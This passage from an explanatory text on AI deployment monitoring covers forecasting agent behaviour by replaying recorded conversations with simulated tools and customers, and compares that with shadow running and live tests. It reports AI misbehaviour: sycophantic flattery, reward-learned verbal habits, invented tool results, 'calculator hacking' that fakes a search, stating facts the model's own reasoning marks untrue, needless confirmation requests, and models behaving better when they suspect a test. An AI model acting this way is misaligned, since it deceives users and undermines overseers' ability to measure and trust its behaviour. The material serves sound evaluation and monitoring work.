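Tracking rates separately for each type of session might have exposed the bug sooner. Suppose 5% of sessions resume after an hour's pause, and the share of those with repeated tool calls doubles from 10% to 20%. The overall rate would rise by only half a point, which is easy to miss. But somebody would have had to decide in advance to separate the resumed sessions. The lower reasoning effort was different, because Anthropic made that change on purpose and its tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence. A monitor could have confirmed that the behaviour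 had changed, but only users could say that they disliked the trade-off.

#### Goblins in ChatGPT

In the second case, nobody was measuring the behaviour. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began to check for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to check for those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

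The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 produced an even larger one. The first clue came from splitting the traffic by configuration. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. OpenAI found that a reward used to train this personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures, and that the habit had spread to answers given without the personality.

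This case also shows why the operator has to separate the two kinds of shift. After OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often, because users could no longer select the configuration that produced most of the mentions. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

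OpenAI had found a similar gap a year earlier, with an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Offline evaluations and a small user trial had looked good, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that no deployment evaluation tracked this behaviour. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

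## Predicting how a changed agent will behave on the same traffic

The support agent's 15% escalation rate for refunds applies only to a specific combination of model version, prompt and tools. If the operator replaces the model, the new rate is unknown. The operator can estimate it before release by replaying recorded requests through the new version. If the operator measured it only after release, customers would be the first to encounter any new faults.

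Database engineers at Airbnb do something similar when they replay recorded queries against two databases and compare the results (Wang and Li, *Beyond synthetic testing*). Airbnb's earlier system couldn't do this accurately because its logs lacked the information needed to reproduce whole transactions. Replaying an agent is harder because its later steps depend on what its tools and the customer send back.

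### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a large test of replay, which they call deployment simulation. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
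4. Label the responses with a judge whose instructions no longer change. The share with each misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same judge to real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task.

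The main results cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), conversations with attached files, and everything sent to the models through OpenAI's programming interface. An agent like the shops' would normally use that interface, so the main results provide little direct evidence about such agents.

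For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Knowledge of the outcomes therefore can't have influenced the second set, but OpenAI didn't have that set when it released the model. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

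### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared replay with two simpler methods. One used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed each rate would match the previous model's.

Replay was clearly better than the challenging prompts at predicting large changes. When a disallowed-content category's rate changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, and over all 27 cases replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses on large changes were for extremism, where they had produced no violations from any model and so predicted no change.

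OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of category and release, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to get here because the rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000 responses, and common misbehaviours mostly stay common. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the actual rates is 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

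The registered test against the previous rates also found no overall gain. It scored each forecast p by

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of real responses with the misbehaviour among N. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count more probable. Replay had the better score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average, with a p-value of 0.66. It did better where rates moved. In the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, it came closer than the previous rate in 8.

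Four categories illustrate the range of results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

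In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21, while the previous rate would have been off by a factor of about 3. An operator who expects little to change may therefore do as well with the last measured rate. Replay is more useful for warning of large changes, though it missed the one in calculator hacking.

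The search for new misbehaviour did better on calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. A retrospective search of replayed conversations would have found it before that release. This is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users send different messages after the release, or because the replay environment differs from production. To separate the two, let r(A → B) be the rate when model A answers messages from conversations with model B, and r(A) the rate when A is in production. The error of the GPT-5.4 forecast is then a product of two ratios:

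r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first ratio on the right compares old conversations with new ones, using the same model and environment. The second compares replay with production, using the same model and conversations. One ratio can be above 1 and the other below, so a good forecast may contain two errors that cancel.

The replay environment caused the largest errors. If it had matched production perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replay and production sampling software, which they have since fixed. Operators can reduce this kind of error by repairing the replay environment, whereas they can't control what customers will ask next month. They can also measure the environment's error before a release by replaying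 the old version on its own traffic.

Choosing recent conversations can reduce the other error. As noted in the discussion of margins, the typical category varied more within one release than between neighbouring releases, but the largest changes were bigger between releases. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover more situations, but later concluded that the latest traffic might have been better.

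Replay would also give misleading results if models could tell it from real use and behaved better as a result. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

### Why tools make replay hard

Suppose the operator replays the jacket owner's session, and the new version of the support agent also looks up the customer's previous order. The old version never made that call, so the trace has no result to return. If the replay used the real tools instead, `issue_refund` would pay the customer again, and even the harmless `lookup_order` would now show that the jacket has already been refunded.

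Recorded results work better when the operator changes only one part of the program. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that runs chosen steps with new code and uses recorded results for the rest. In one of its six test incidents, an agent mistook an order's ID for the refund amount. To test a new limit on refunds, the developer replays the model's recorded request and runs the new refund tool on it. In all six incidents, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. A comparison method that also replayed the tool's recorded result couldn't distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code, because it never ran the new code.

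Chronicle matches recorded results to calls by count, so the second call to a tool gets the second recorded result. If the number of calls to a recorded step changes, the replay stops with an error, but it doesn't detect a change in order alone. If the new version of the support agent paid before checking eligibility, each tool would still run once, and the replay could return every recorded result without a warning. The six incidents used simulated models and only three steps each. The method suits regression tests for known incidents, but a new model may make different requests from the start.

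The customer's messages cause the same difficulty. If the new version doesn't ask the jacket's owner for a photograph, the reply "here is the photograph" no longer fits the conversation. Williams and colleagues mostly avoid this by replaying a single response. In preliminary experiments, they found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

That shortcut works less well for the support agent, because its specification counts whole sessions. If the old version checked eligibility before the point where the replay begins, the replay can't show whether the new version would have. The operator therefore needs to start from the customer's first message and have a language model play the customer, using the recorded conversation as a guide.

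### Simulating the tools

Williams and colleagues also tested replay on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex. A second language model, the simulator, wrote the tool results. It could use four kinds of information:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
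- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

To test realism, a third model, the discriminator, saw the start of a session and had to pick the real ending over a simulated one. When the simulation used none of the extra information, the discriminator picked wrongly 11.6% of the time. When it used all four kinds, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each kind of information seemed to help by itself, and combining them seemed to help more.

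Realistic endings don't guarantee accurate rates, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. But the sample included only sessions for which they had the full state of the code, and the original session is a less reliable guide when the new model acts very differently. Instead of old code, the support agent's operator would need each order record and refund policy as it stood on the day of the original session.

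OpenAI has since used simulated tools for two releases. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it predicted from replay that the model would misbehave severely in coding more often than GPT-5.5, and it found an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the next model with GPT-5.6 on the same 54,218 coding tasks. The judge flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6's, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

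The new model may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 and 0.76% in the original traffic. The new model still had 57% fewer severe flags on tasks where neither model expressed such a suspicion, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The discriminator, now a newer model, mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 42.6% of pairs, so it could often find some difference.

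An imperfect simulation could make the agent suspect it is being tested. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one participant wrote that models mention being tested when tools return errors or a file has changed unexpectedly. This happens in real use too, so the operator should reproduce the usual rate of tool errors instead of removing them all.

### Replaying public conversations

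Researchers outside an AI company can't use its private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. The team replayed 100,000 conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were correct in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

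*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and 19 categories. Predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the production rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, which leaves little opportunity for long tasks with tools.

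Outsiders can thus use public conversations to make a rough ranking of chat models. But these conversations are a poor basis for forecasting how the support agent will behave, because they don't contain the shops' orders, policies or mix of requests.

### Replay, shadow running and live comparison

Operators have two other ways to test a new version on real requests. In shadow running, they send the new version the same live requests as the old one and log its answers without showing them to users, as Bureau of AI's *Shadow Deployment* explains. In a randomised live comparison, they randomly assign each customer to one of the versions. Commercial tools now support such comparisons for agents, including the product described in InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026).

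| Method | Main source of bias | Cost | Risk to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old requests, simulated tools and simulated customers | Model calls and building the simulator | None from the new version's actions, if the tools are isolated |
| Shadow running | The customer reacts only to the old version | A second set of model calls for each shadowed session | None from the new version's actions, if it cannot change real data |
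| Randomised live comparison | Little for the period tested, if the versions don't affect each other | Waiting for enough sessions | Customers experience the new version's mistakes |

Shadow running removes some of replay's problems. The requests are current, and `lookup_order` can return the real record while it is still accurate. But the operator must still simulate `issue_refund`, and if the new version asks a question that the old one didn't, no customer will answer it.

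Only the live comparison includes customers' real reactions. The operator should assign each customer, rather than each session, to one version, so that the jacket's owner doesn't switch versions halfway through a claim. If both versions write to the same notes about each shop, one version's mistakes can affect the other and make the comparison less reliable.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refund escalation from 15% to 18%, a live test with customers split evenly needs about 2,400 independent refund sessions for each version, which takes 11 days. If only 10% of customers get the new version, the test takes about 33 days but exposes fewer customers to a possible fault, because the new version handles only about 1,400 refund sessions instead of 2,400.

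Replay can stop a bad version before it reaches any customer, so it makes sense to start there and then release the new version to a small random share of customers. Shadow running is worth adding when recent requests differ from the recorded ones or the old state of the data is too hard to reconstruct.

### A procedure for the support agent

The operator wants to know how a new model would affect refund escalation. The main precaution is to replay the old version first, because the replay can be checked against the traces of what that version actually did.

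1. **Choose the requests.** The operator draws 2,000 refund requests at random from the latest four weeks, and samples the other request types separately. Datadog recommends keeping a set that matches production apart from one with extra hard cases, so that the hard cases don't distort the overall rate.
2. **Replay the old version.** It escalated 15% of these requests in production but escalates 21% in replay. Two runs of one request differ about 10% of the time, so chance would explain a gap of only about 1.4 points. The traces show that the simulated `lookup_order` fails too often, and that the agent escalates after a failure. Once the operator has corrected this, the replayed rate is 16%, which is close enough.
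3. **Replay the new version.** The requests, simulator and labelling rules stay the same. The new version escalates 19%.
4. **Adjust the forecast.** The new version escalates 3 points more than the old one in replay, so the forecast for production is 15% + 3 points, or 18%.
5. **Add the uncertainty.** If the two versions' decisions on the same request have a correlation of 0.6, the 3-point difference has a margin of about 1.5 points. It would be 2.4 points if each version had received different requests. Allowing also for chance variation in the production rates, the forecast is roughly 16% to 20%.

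The adjustment in step 4 assumes that replay raises both versions' rates by the same number of percentage points. If replay instead multiplies both rates by the same factor, the forecast is 15% × 19/16, or 17.8%, which is close to step 4's 18%. The choice can matter much more for rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs 5 times per 100,000 sessions in production, 10 times in the old version's replay and 20 times in the new version's, adding the difference gives a forecast of 15, while scaling by the ratio gives 10. When the forecasts differ this much, the operator should improve the simulator before relying on either.

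OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, between a replay of the new model and a replay of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both have less effect. It also replays GPT-5.5 on its own traffic to measure how far replay results differ from production. The median difference was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as concealing uncertainty. Several of the differences for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

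The forecast of 18% is at the top of the support agent's tolerance band, so the head of customer support should decide before the release whether to add staff or ask for changes to the agent.

#### Checking the forecast afterwards

Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be forecasts that developers score after release. A specification for the new version can work the same way. Before release, the operator records the expected rate and interval for each request type, the assumed traffic mix, and the versions of the simulator, rules and judge. After release, the operator recalculates the overall forecast with the actual traffic mix, so that a rush of gift returns doesn't count as an error in predicting the agent's behavior.

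The score should compare the replay forecast with the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. If the new version escalates 17% of refund requests, the replay forecast of 18% is 1 percentage point too high and the old rate of 15% is 2 points too low. Replay would be more accurate for this behaviour, but the operator needs results for many behaviours and releases to know how much to trust it.

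Such a record requires stable measurements. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had substantially changed its simulation software after making them. The operator should therefore keep the old software and judge working until the results are in, even if better versions are available for the next forecast.
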